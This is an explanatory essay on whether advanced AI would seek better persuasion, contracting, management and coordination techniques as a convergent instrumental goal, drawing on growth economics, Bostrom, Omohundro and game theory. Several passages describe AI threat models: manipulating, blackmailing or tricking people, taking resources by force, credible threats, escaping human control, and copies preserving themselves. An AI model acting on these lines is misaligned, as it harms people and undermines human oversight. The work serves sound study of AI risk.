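# Social and organizational techniques as technology an advanced AI would seek

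## Technology in the economist's sense and goals that serve almost any purpose

Social techniques are repeatable methods of getting agents, human or artificial, to act together or to act as one wishes. Examples include sales pitches, employment contracts, shift rotas, voting rules and arms treaties. Economists often count such methods as technology, alongside engines and seeds. Some theorists of artificial intelligence argue that almost any capable agent would seek better technology, because it helps with nearly everything. Together, these ideas suggest that an advanced AI would work to improve its means of persuading, contracting, managing and coordinating. Whether this follows depends partly on what "technology" means, because the two groups do not always use the word in the same way.

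### Technology as a relation between inputs and outputs

In everyday speech technology means devices. Economists who study growth use the word for something more abstract, the relation between what goes into production and what comes out of it. They write it as

Y = A·F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital (tools, machines, buildings), L is labour, and F is a formula that combines the two inputs into one quantity. A is a multiplier, so when it rises, the same capital and labour yield more. The whole relation is called the production function. The American economist Robert Solow made this way of thinking standard with papers in 1956 and 1957. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, an essay published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that the 1957 paper used "technical change" as shorthand for any shift in the function, whatever its cause. In this sense, technology can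 improve without anyone inventing a machine.

Take a workshop with ten joiners and ten benches that makes 40 chairs a week. Each joiner builds whole chairs and crosses the floor to fetch every part. The owner moves the benches into a line and gives each joiner one step of the work, and output rises to 50 chairs. She has hired nobody and bought no tools, and the hours are the same. Suppose that F(K, L) = K^0.25 · L^0.75, a common textbook form, so that ten benches and ten joiners give F = 10. Then A was 4 before the move and is 5 after it, a rise of 25 per cent. Hiring would have worked differently. An eleventh joiner in the old layout would lift F to about 10.7 and output to about 43 chairs, with A still at 4. (The extra chairs take extra timber, which this two-input form ignores. Official industry figures count materials, energy and services as inputs too.)

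Nobody observes A directly, so statisticians estimate it by dividing measured output by measured inputs. The result is total factor productivity, which captures the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of lecture notes, gives two of the assumptions behind this calculation, that each input earns what its last unit adds to output and that doubling every input doubles output. If either is false, the estimate of A includes the resulting error, along with the effects of everything else that nobody measured.

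That remainder has several sources. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says its productivity figures reflect technological change, returns to scale, a more skilled workforce and better management techniques, among other things, and an archived Bureau release also lists organizational changes in production. So the rearranged benches would show up in the official number. But the Bureau lists technological change and better management separately, while Solow's shorthand covers both. Calling a management method technology because it raises A is partly a choice of words. The economist Richard Nelson called ways of organizing joint work "social technologies", a term that recognizes their similarity to other technologies while still distinguishing them.

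A can rise even when nothing has become more efficient. If the owner talks her joiners into working through lunch without pay, and she records the number of workers but not their hours, output rises while measured inputs stay the same. A then rises because she hasn't counted the joiners' extra work as an input.

### Instrumental convergence and technological perfection

The idea from AI theory starts with a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it get something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If he is right, we can infer little about a system's final goals from the fact that it is intelligent.

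Bostrom's answer was the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. His five categories are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Filing a tax return is an everyday example of an instrumental goal that serves many purposes. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but in a modern society people with very different aims have reason to do it, because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with most of those aims.

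In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, whom Bostrom credits with the pioneering papers on the subject, wrote that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word "drives" was misleading because it suggests an urge, and people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. The thesis describes a reason, which an agent can recognize and other reasons can outweigh.

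The thesis also relies on an inference from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may therefore not pursue something useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal model of the claim that power is convergent. He found some truth in the claim but thought it might predict little, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without already knowing its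 final goals. He found it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Despite these doubts, the field has not abandoned the thesis. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes it as foundational to current work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and still includes technological perfection among the goals that the literature identifies.

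Bostrom calls the convergent goal of seeking better technology "technological perfection". At its simplest, he wrote, this means "seeking more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". This is nearly the same as raising A, except in how output is valued. National statistics value it at market prices, roughly what buyers will pay, while an agent in Bostrom's sense values it by its own final goals, so the sand-counter's output is counted sand.

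In Bostrom's examples, an AI might want more efficient algorithms so that its mental functions run faster on the same hardware. An agent whose goals call for building things might want engineering methods that produce a wider range of structures faster and more reliably, with less material and energy. The agent has to weigh these benefits against the resources and effort needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it, and fit it to the technology already in place. In the workshop, suppose moving the benches closes the shop for two weeks, so the owner loses 80 chairs. At ten extra chairs a week, she needs eight weeks after reopening to make up the loss. If she has nine weeks left on her lease, she makes 360 chairs by leaving the benches where they are and 350 by moving them. Even a better method may therefore not be worth adopting, and Bostrom adds that the balance also depends on the agent's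 social setting.

Bostrom's largest examples concern what he calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could each be one. The 2012 paper uses the term more narrowly, for a superintelligent agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition, and the argument about AI goals depends on this narrower sense. Bostrom thought such an agent would have reason to perfect any technology that let it shape the world to its liking. He named self-replicating space probes, which could extend its reach beyond the Solar System, and molecular nanotechnology, or manufacturing at the scale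 of molecules.

### From machines to methods of organizing

Algorithms, engineering, probes and nanotechnology are all physical technology, ways of turning materials, energy or computation into something wanted. The examples do not include management, law or persuasion. When Bostrom turns from technology to resources in the 2012 paper, he gives both the same rationale, that "both technology and resources facilitate physical construction projects".

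Bostrom uses a wider definition of technology in *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 essay for a companion to the philosophy of technology. He includes "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles", and calls technology in this sense the fundamental cause of long-term economic growth. In a longer essay with the same title, also from 2009, he defines technology as the sum of all useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. In a footnote, he classes a particular farmer's tractor as capital and the information needed to make tractors as technology. By that rule, the joiners' benches are capital (K) and the plan for arranging them is technology (A).

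So the claim that technological perfection extends to social techniques is an inference that combines a premise about agents' reasons from a 2012 paper with a definition of technology from a 2009 text. The 2012 paper does not state the claim itself.

The inference is fair as far as the wording goes, because a better-run workshop turns inputs into valued outputs more efficiently. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper about inventions that could destroy civilization, again counts institutional designs and organizational techniques as technology, and adds ideologies and memes. However, it makes no claim about what an AI would want.

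The difference in the texts' purposes matters more than the difference in wording. The 2009 text is about human growth over centuries, and an institution that raises output benefits the society that adopts it. The 2012 text is about what a single agent has reason to seek, and a rule that makes a whole society richer may leave a given agent worse off. For example, an honest auditing system can make a country more productive while being a nuisance to a firm that wants to hide its losses.

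When Bostrom did discuss the social abilities of AI, he also tended to put them under headings other than technology. The 2012 paper covers credible promises in its section on keeping final goals intact. Chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the abilities that would most help an AI take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, lists "social manipulation" and "technology research" separately in its summary. This is weak evidence, because the list is of skills rather than goals, but it suggests that he did not usually treat persuasion as a technology.

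One could avoid this difficulty by dropping the word "technology" and asking of social techniques what Bostrom asked of everything on his list, whether being better at them would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations. The case for social techniques then cannot rely on how plausible the claim is for engines and algorithms. It therefore helps to know what social techniques are, and most fall into five families.

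Persuasion changes what others believe or want. A charity that mails two versions of an appeal and keeps the one that brings in more money has improved a technique of persuasion.

Contracts, in a broad sense, change what a party will do after making a promise. In an unusual example from Bostrom's 2012 paper, an agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to deliver, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has. Agents that could openly rewrite their own goals could enforce deals among themselves this way, while people have to rely on deposits and courts.

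Management practices are ways of organizing the work of people a manager already directs. The line of benches is one example, and double-entry bookkeeping is an older and more widely used one.

Institutional design sets rules for people whom the designer does not direct. Mechanism design is the theory of choosing those rules so that people who follow their own interests still produce the intended result. The shorter of the two 2009 essays mentions prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if some event happens. The traders want profit, and their trading produces a price that others can use as a forecast.

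Coordination mechanisms align the choices of independent parties when none of them is in charge. In *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom imagined a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on each other, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code spreads without anyone imposing it. If the code prescribed enough, he thought, it could turn a whole world into a singleton in his original, broader sense.

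The families overlap. An employment contract is also a management tool, and a treaty needs persuasion before anyone signs it. But the families differ in how much they depend on the other party's consent and understanding, so a general claim about "social techniques" may hold for only some of them.

Do these methods count as technology in more than name? They would have to raise output, as the workshop's new layout did, and an agent would have to be able to store, copy and improve them as it could a machine design. Would most capable agents, with most goals, seek to improve them, given the resources this takes and the fact that an agent may have nobody to persuade or bargain with? If an AI did improve them, how far would that amount to manipulation (influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement) or to seeking power over others? A rise in productivity, A, doesn't settle this last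 question, because the workshop owner who moved the benches and the one who talked her joiners out of their lunch hour both raised it.

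## The case that almost any capable agent would improve its social techniques

An agent that depends on others spends something each time it deals with them, whether time, money or attention. Cheaper dealings leave more for whatever the agent finally wants. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Most goals require resources that other agents hold, or actions that other agents would have to take.
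2. Better social techniques lower the cost of getting those resources and actions.
3. An agent pays once to develop a technique and gains the saving every time it uses it.
4. A capable agent notices this and acts on it.

If all four are true, almost any capable agent will work on its social techniques until further work would use more resources than it saves.

### Where the premises come from

Much of this case comes from Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems would tend both to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. He explained the first tendency in a conference talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). For almost all goals, he said, a system can do better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy it can put to work). That covers half of premise 1. The other half, that somebody else holds these resources, appears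 only as a condition in his later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If others have resources, he wrote, systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument needs this condition to hold, and it does for any AI that runs in a data centre that people own, on electricity that people sell.

Premise 3, that the saving recurs, is Omohundro's efficiency argument. He said in the talk that a system that improves its algorithms will perform better "forever". In the 2013 text he compared the resources used once to discover and install the improvement with a benefit that lasts for the system's lifetime. So the system gains more if it makes the improvement sooner. His examples are all physical or computational. Omohundro (2007), an earlier paper on self-improving AI, lists algorithm optimization, data compression and atomically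 precise structures. But the reasoning also applies to social techniques, because an hour that an agent saves by haggling less is as useful to it as an hour that it saves by searching a database faster.

Premise 4 comes from Bostrom, who wrote that a more intelligent agent is more likely, other things equal, to recognize its instrumental reasons. This supports the claim that a capable agent would notice those reasons, but not that noticing them would lead it to act, a step Thorstad questioned.

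Premise 2 has to be added because neither writer argued that an agent can keep improving its ways of persuading or contracting as engineers improve an engine. For the premise to be true, there must be room for improvement, and the improved method must keep working after other people have encountered it. A faster sorting algorithm works equally well however often it is used, but a sales pitch may stop working if earlier customers have told later ones about it.

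### A thousand deals

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how the premises work together. An agent has to make 1,000 deals, and each takes 10 hours to negotiate, or 10,000 hours in all. It could develop a better contract form, with standard clauses for the points that usually cause delay. The form would take 200 hours to develop and would cut each negotiation to 9 hours. With it, the agent spends 9,000 hours negotiating and 200 on development, so it comes out 800 hours ahead. An agent with only 100 deals to make would spend 1,100 hours instead of 1,000, so it should keep the old form. The general rule is that developing a technique pays when

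n · s > d

where n is the number of uses, s is the saving per use and d is the cost of development. Here the agent breaks even at 200 deals.

Three agents with unrelated final goals could each have the same opportunity. The first aims to reduce malaria deaths in a certain region and needs agreements with village councils to hand out mosquito nets. The second, the chess robot from Omohundro's papers, aims to win as many games as possible against good players and has to arrange each match. The third aims to learn more decimals of pi and rents computing time in large blocks.

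| Final goal | Deals needed | Hours with the old form | Hours with the new form, development included | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer malaria deaths | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,200 | 800 |
| More chess wins | 400 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 200 |
| More decimals of pi | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | −100 |

All three agents face the same calculation, and none of them has to care about contracts for their own sake. The result depends on how often each agent has to deal with others, which depends partly on its final goal. The malaria agent needs clauses about deliveries and the chess robot needs clauses about fees and dates, so a form that one develops may be useless to the other. But each agent has a reason to improve its dealings if it deals with others often enough. Timing also matters, as Omohundro noted. If the malaria agent develops its form only after 600 deals, it gains 200 hours instead of 800,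 and after 800 deals it gains nothing.

An agent may also have reason to improve a technique but not to perfect it. Suppose that a second revision of the form would save another half hour per deal and take 400 hours. The malaria agent would gain 100 hours from it, and the chess robot would lose 200. A third revision that saved a quarter of an hour per deal and took 800 hours would take more time than it saved for any of the agents. Social techniques also compete with other uses of the same effort. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, a system should move resources between its parts until an extra unit would add equally to its goals in any of them. If the malaria agent has 400 hours to spare and could use them to plan delivery routes that save 600 hours of driving, it should plan the routes before it revises the form again.

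An agent can also get a better technique without inventing it. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and the same applies to contract forms. If a law firm sells a ready-made form for the equivalent of 50 hours' work, the pi-calculating agent should buy it, because its total would be 950 hours instead of 1,000. So the argument supports seeking better social techniques in more cases than it supports researching them.

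The figures in the table would be the same if the technique were dishonest, for example if a forged reference, rather than the new form, made each seller agree an hour sooner. Omohundro's chess robot wants money for chess books and tutors, and he argues that this gives it a reason to rob banks, because nothing in its goal counts against robbery. An agent would need another reason to prefer the new form, such as the risk of getting caught or a final goal that fraud would damage.

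### Copying a manager that works

So far, each agent has had to do all the development work itself. Suppose instead that ten pi-calculating agents have the same owner and 100 deals each to make. If they are human branch offices, each office saves 100 hours by using the new form but spends, say, 90 training its staff. Together the ten save 100 hours, which is less than the 200 that the form took to develop. If they are copies of one program, the owner can install the form in all of them with almost no effort, and they save 1,000 hours, or 800 after subtracting development time. Easy copying therefore gives agents that rarely make deals a reason to share in improvements that none of them would make alone.

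The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applied this reasoning to management. He imagined Google replacing all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but the copies could review every change to the software and conduct every negotiation. The firm could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, and it could afford to train each kind of worker very thoroughly because the cost would be spread over thousands of copies. Each copy would pass what it learned back to a central model, which would send out improved copies.

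Human firms can do some of this with manuals and training courses, but a lot of know-how isn't passed on. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who are not interchangeable or easy to copy. A company that opens a second office can send its handbook there, but it can't copy the judgement of the manager who made the first office work, as it could if that manager were software.

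Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges that the essay is speculation, giving a 25 per cent chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work. It also concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a person can do. One claim seems too strong even for those systems. Patel writes that a firm of copies would have no principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the trouble that arises when people work for someone whose interests differ from their own. But copies with identical goals can still have conflicting interests. If a firm made 30,000 copies of a manager that wanted the biggest possible budget for its own division, the copies would fight over the budget. Even if the copies shared a goal, Omohundro expected each to want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. So copies might still need ways to check on one another. Patel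 does expect a worse principal-agent problem at the top of the firm, between AI workers who know everything about the business and outside shareholders who know almost nothing about it.

Copying may also change which techniques an agent has most reason to improve. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained firms as a way to avoid the costs of using the market, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms for every task. If copies make it very cheap to organize work inside a firm, the firm will do more of its own work and sign fewer contracts with outsiders. The agent running it would then use its management techniques more often and its contract forms less, so under the rule n · s > d it would have more reason to improve the management techniques.

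### Promises that others can check

Many deals fail because one party has to go first. Suppose the pi-calculating agent offers to pay for computing time after using it. Once it has the decimals, paying won't get it any more of them, so a seller who knows what the agent wants will refuse or demand a deposit. The agent may plan to pay so that others will deal with it later, but it has no such reason if it expects to need nothing more.

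Bostrom's remedy is for the agent to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. This works because the agent still cares about keeping its promise after it has got what it wanted from the deal. Bostrom thought that agents would normally protect their final goals from change, since a future self with other goals would work for something else. He treated commitment as an exception, in which an agent gets more of what it wants by changing its final goals. In terms of the four premises, the agent makes the change once and then saves the cost of deposits and guarantees on every deal with someone who can verify it.

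Game theorists have a precise model of how such checking could work. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from two computer users who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. With illustrative payoffs, each user gets 3 if both open their disks and 1 if neither does. If only one does, that user gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other user does, each does better by keeping the disk closed (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both keep it closed and get 1, although they could have had 3.

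Now suppose that each user hands in a program that will make the choice, and that each program can read the other's text. One user submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, open the disk. Otherwise, keep it closed.*

If the other user submits the same text, the programs match, both disks open, and each user gets 3. If the other user submits anything else, the match fails, the first disk stays closed, and the other user can get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium. The two cooperate in a game they play only once, without a court to enforce cooperation or a reputation to protect. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and credit Tennenholtz with developing the formal version.

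Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, with suitable programs, players can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each of them at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down, which is 1 in the disk game. Suppose the programs make the first user always open the disk and the second toss a coin. On average, the first user gets 1.5 and the second gets 4. The first user cannot profit by submitting a different program, because the second program would respond by keeping its disk closed, and the first user would get at most 1. The lopsided arrangement is therefore as stable as the fair one, and so is the arrangement in which both disks stay closed. Parties that can read each other's programs can trust a bargain, but they still have to agree on which one, and an agent that is better at persuading or threatening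 may get a bargain that favors it.

The simple program is also fragile. If one user adds a blank line, the texts no longer match, and both users are back to 1. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. It can cooperate with programs that look very different from it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to a much wider range of bargains, but also proves that programs of this kind cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they have access to the same random numbers.

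All these models assume that the program a player shows is the one that runs and that the player carries out its decision. Two AI agents on separate servers have no such guarantee, since either could display one program and run another. For systems built on neural networks, even an honest display might reveal little about what the agent will do. Two users who confirm that they run the same network could still have given it different instructions, and nobody can tell from the network's billions of numbers whether it has a final goal of keeping promises. Software agents might therefore be able to make promises that human organizations can't, but only after somebody builds a way to verify them. An agent that expected to make many deals would have reason to help build it.

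The same ability makes threats credible. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that an agent in a conflict could add a desire for retribution to its goals and then reveal the change to its opponent. The opponent would know that the agent would retaliate even at a loss to itself, and might back down. This too is a social technique that an agent develops once and uses repeatedly, but the other party would prefer that the agent didn't have it.

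Whether an agent has more use for promises or for threats depends on which would get it more of what it wants. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much an AI expects to get from cooperating, from attacking successfully and from attacking and failing. Suppose, again with invented values, that cooperation is worth 60 to an AI, successful aggression 100 and failed aggression 0. The AI does better by attacking if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If people could commit to a settlement worth 80 to the AI, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Shulman suggested commitments of this kind, along with building AI systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. The AI would have to believe the offer, so people would need a good commitment technique as much as the AI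 would.

### Social manipulation as a separate ability

Bostrom's 2014 list of an AI's possible abilities separates social manipulation from technology research. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the other four abilities are improving its own intelligence, strategizing, hacking and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Technology research would give it weapons, surveillance and space transport.

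The separation doesn't weaken the four-premise argument, which doesn't depend on calling persuasion a technology. The list gives the argument some support, because the uses of social manipulation involve getting things that other people control. That support is limited, because Bostrom was asking what would help an AI that already aimed at world control, which is a much narrower question than what would help almost any agent. His social manipulation heading also covers only some social and organizational techniques. Contracts and management practices would fit better under economic productivity, if they belong on the list at all.

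According to the guide, an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to produce others, so one with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills. This weakens the case for a separate goal of improving social techniques, because the most efficient way to get better at negotiating might be to get better at thinking in general. Suppose the malaria agent could spend 200 hours on an upgrade that made it faster at everything, including route planning and accounts, and cut each negotiation from 10 hours to 9. It would choose the upgrade over the contract form. Its social techniques would improve as a by-product, and an observer who saw only the shorter negotiations could easily conclude that it had set out to improve them.

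## The case that it depends on whom the agent must deal with

How often an agent has to make deals depends on who else is around and what they control. An AI that rents its computers and buys its electricity has to deal with people constantly. If it owned a power station, a chip factory and enough robots to run both, it might go for years without dealing with anyone. On this view, an AI has a strong reason to improve its social techniques while others control what it needs, and that reason weakens as it finds ways to do without them.

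### Bostrom's qualifications

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom attached such conditions to the goal of technological perfection. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but he thought the Luddites, hand weavers who expected the looms to make their skills worthless, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. He concluded that better technology counts as a widely convergent goal only if one considers it in a particular social context and judges its benefits and drawbacks by a specified agent's final values. The same is true of social techniques. For example, a firm that wants to hide its losses has reason to oppose honest auditing.

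An agent may also stop needing a skill. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He uses the example to show that intelligence can use more resources than its benefits justify. For the same reason, an agent that no longer had to bargain with anyone could give up its bargaining skills.

Rivals complicate matters further, in ways that Bostrom said "we do not currently fully comprehend". Taking resources by force from a rival of similar strength is hard, which makes contracts and treaties with it more valuable. But such a rival can also copy a technique or learn to resist it. If two AIs compete for the same customers and both get better at advertising, their gains may cancel out, but either would lose customers if it stopped improving while the other continued. An AI without rivals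 would not have this reason to keep improving.

Even the singleton, the unopposed agent that Bostrom expected to perfect many technologies, might leave some of them undeveloped. He gives five possible reasons in a footnote. Applied to social techniques, they might work like this:

- The singleton sees no use for the technique. An AI that nobody can vote out doesn't need to get better at election campaigns.
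- The technique would cost too much for what it brings, perhaps because the singleton cares far less about the distant future than about the present. A method of bargaining with alien civilizations could take a century to develop and might not be needed for a million years.
- One of its final goals rules the technique out. An AI that wanted people to make up their own minds would leave subliminal advertising alone.
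- The singleton is not certain that it will remain stable, and the technique could threaten it from within or make a collapse worse. Bostrom's own example is a world government that avoids technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they also have good uses.
- It has bound itself not to develop the technique. It may have promised to do no research on mind control in return for people's cooperation, and the promise still holds after it has become inconvenient.

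Social techniques carry a particular risk of rebellion, because people who learn one can use it against whoever taught them. For example, work crews that use a messaging system to arrange their own shifts can also use it to organize a strike. An unopposed AI could therefore have reason to improve some methods of coordination and suppress others.

### Doing without the other party

An agent that needs something from others can sometimes replace them with machines. The malaria agent, for example, had 1,000 agreements to make with village councils and could save 800 hours by developing a better contract form. Suppose it could instead spend 3,000 hours arranging for drones to deliver nets to 900 of the villages without any agreement. The remaining 100 deals would take 1,000 hours with the old form, for a total of 4,000 hours, compared with 9,200 for the new form and no drones. Since the new form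 saves time only above 200 deals, the agent should use the drones and keep the old form.

Force can replace contracts in a similar way. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and nobody responds, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals the zinc and people punish it. It will buy only if it expects to be punished for stealing, and people will punish it only if doing so harms them less than the theft. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more general point that one does not have to compensate people if one can force them to work or take their resources.

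Taking a resource is different from forcing people to work, however. A thief needs no further help from the owner of a warehouse full of zinc. But if the zinc is still in the ground, someone has to give the miners orders, check what they dig and find out how much more they could have dug. Forced labour therefore removes the need for a fair contract but still requires a lot of management, while a mining robot removes the need for both. Thompson adds that not even a very powerful AI can steal goods that do not exist yet. If people threatened to produce only enough to live on, the AI might do better by paying them in advance. That works only as long as people can make something that the AI cannot get more cheaply another way.

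Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this condition will fail. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) discusses the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In its example, the countries of Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes all the buns and trades half of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

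The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians and their labour continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that the law of comparative advantage did not protect horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. He thinks it would be odd if people on Earth could use a given amount of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. If they could not, it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what people make with it.

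Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the broader view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the book's website, argues that almost no problem would benefit from human involvement once a superintelligence was working on it. To be worth keeping around, people would have to be the best way of getting something the AI wanted, not just a useful one. The page cites chess, where a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. It adds that a superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design a variety of AI minds.

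Chess is a limited test, since a chess program does not have to repair its own power supply. But an AI that could do everything people do at lower cost, and that didn't value people for their own sake, would have almost no use for techniques of persuading people or making contracts with them.

### Before the AI can manage alone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to rely on people's help or equipment before it reaches that position. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page on their site, suggests that it would use human factories, computers and laboratories until it was self-sufficient. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, it could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking, much as some crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. So one can accept their view of superintelligence and still expect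 social techniques to matter a great deal before it arrives.

Estimates of how long this period will last vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems will be able to maintain themselves and increase their numbers without human labour, including in mining materials and making chips. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

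A capable AI's dependence on people would start only once that AI exists, so these forecasts do not directly measure how long it would last. Cotra recalled that Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but lacked enough robot bodies. If capable AI arrives in ten years and the robots arrive in 50, the AI depends on people for 40 years. At 100 deals a year, it makes 4,000 deals in that time and should develop the better contract form. If the robots arrive only a year after the AI, it makes 100 deals and should not develop that form.

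During this period, the AI might need many people or only a few. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Cotra suggested perhaps a thousand people could keep a population of AIs running. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because some jobs have to be done in particular places, such as a certain copper mine in Chile. He thought such a society might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, but he hoped nobody would put up with it. Getting tens of millions of people to do so would take persuasion, pay and management, or a great deal of force.

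Some of what these people know is also hard to obtain without them. Lee gave the example of workers in Taiwan's chip factories who know which settings a particular machine needs. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system that keeps it running unless it could do all this work itself, and that it could not be sure of that without testing.

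Even a short period of dependence could matter a great deal if it determined whether the AI ever became independent. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. If everything the AI wanted depended on those two people, it would have reason to put enormous effort into winning them over, even though two deals would not justify developing a general contract form that saves an hour each time. A large enough saving per use, s, can make up for a very small number of uses, n. But the effort might go into studying those two people in particular, and the result might be of little use with anyone else.

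### What a team of copies would still need

If the AI no longer needs people and consists of many copies of one program, all with the same goal, its situation is very similar to the one described by the economic theory of teams. The members of a team want the same thing but control different decisions and have different information. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak 1955) presented the team as a particularly simple form of organization, and Marschak and Roy Radner went on to develop the theory. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner 1972) suggests picturing an engineer who programs a set of computers connected by channels of limited capacity, which would be much like the AI's copies.

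A small invented example shows what such a team gains from organization. Two copies of the malaria agent, A and B, look after one district each. Every morning a shared depot has one spare lorry-load of nets. Each copy can see whether its own district has an outbreak, but not whether the other district does. Each district has a 50% chance of an outbreak, independent of the other. The load prevents 10 cases of malaria in a district with an outbreak and 4 in a district without one. Each trip to the depot uses money that would otherwise prevent 2 cases in that copy's district. If both copies send a lorry, one comes back empty.

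If they cannot communicate, their best rule is for each to send a lorry only when its own district has an outbreak. If A can tell B each morning whether A's district has an outbreak, A follows the same rule and B sends a lorry exactly when A does not. The table gives the cases prevented, minus the cost of the trips.

| A's district | B's district | No messages | A reports to B |
|---|---|---|---|
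| Outbreak | Outbreak | 6 | 8 |
| Outbreak | Quiet | 8 | 8 |
| Quiet | Outbreak | 8 | 8 |
| Quiet | Quiet | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 6.5 |

One yes-or-no message a day prevents one more case on average, even though the copies already want exactly the same things. A reply from B would add nothing, because the load already goes where it does the most good and only one lorry makes the trip. The improvement comes from sending the right information and having a rule about who does what.

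If A and B were separate charities that each cared only about its own district, the same message could do harm. When A's district was quiet, A could falsely report an outbreak to get the nets and prevent 2 more cases there. As long as B believed these reports, the combined average for the two districts would fall to 5, less than they would achieve without messages. The charities would need inspections, fines or some other reason for A to tell the truth. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) studies this sort of organization, whose members may pursue aims quite different from its own. Copies with a shared goal could do without the inspections and fines, but they would still need the message.

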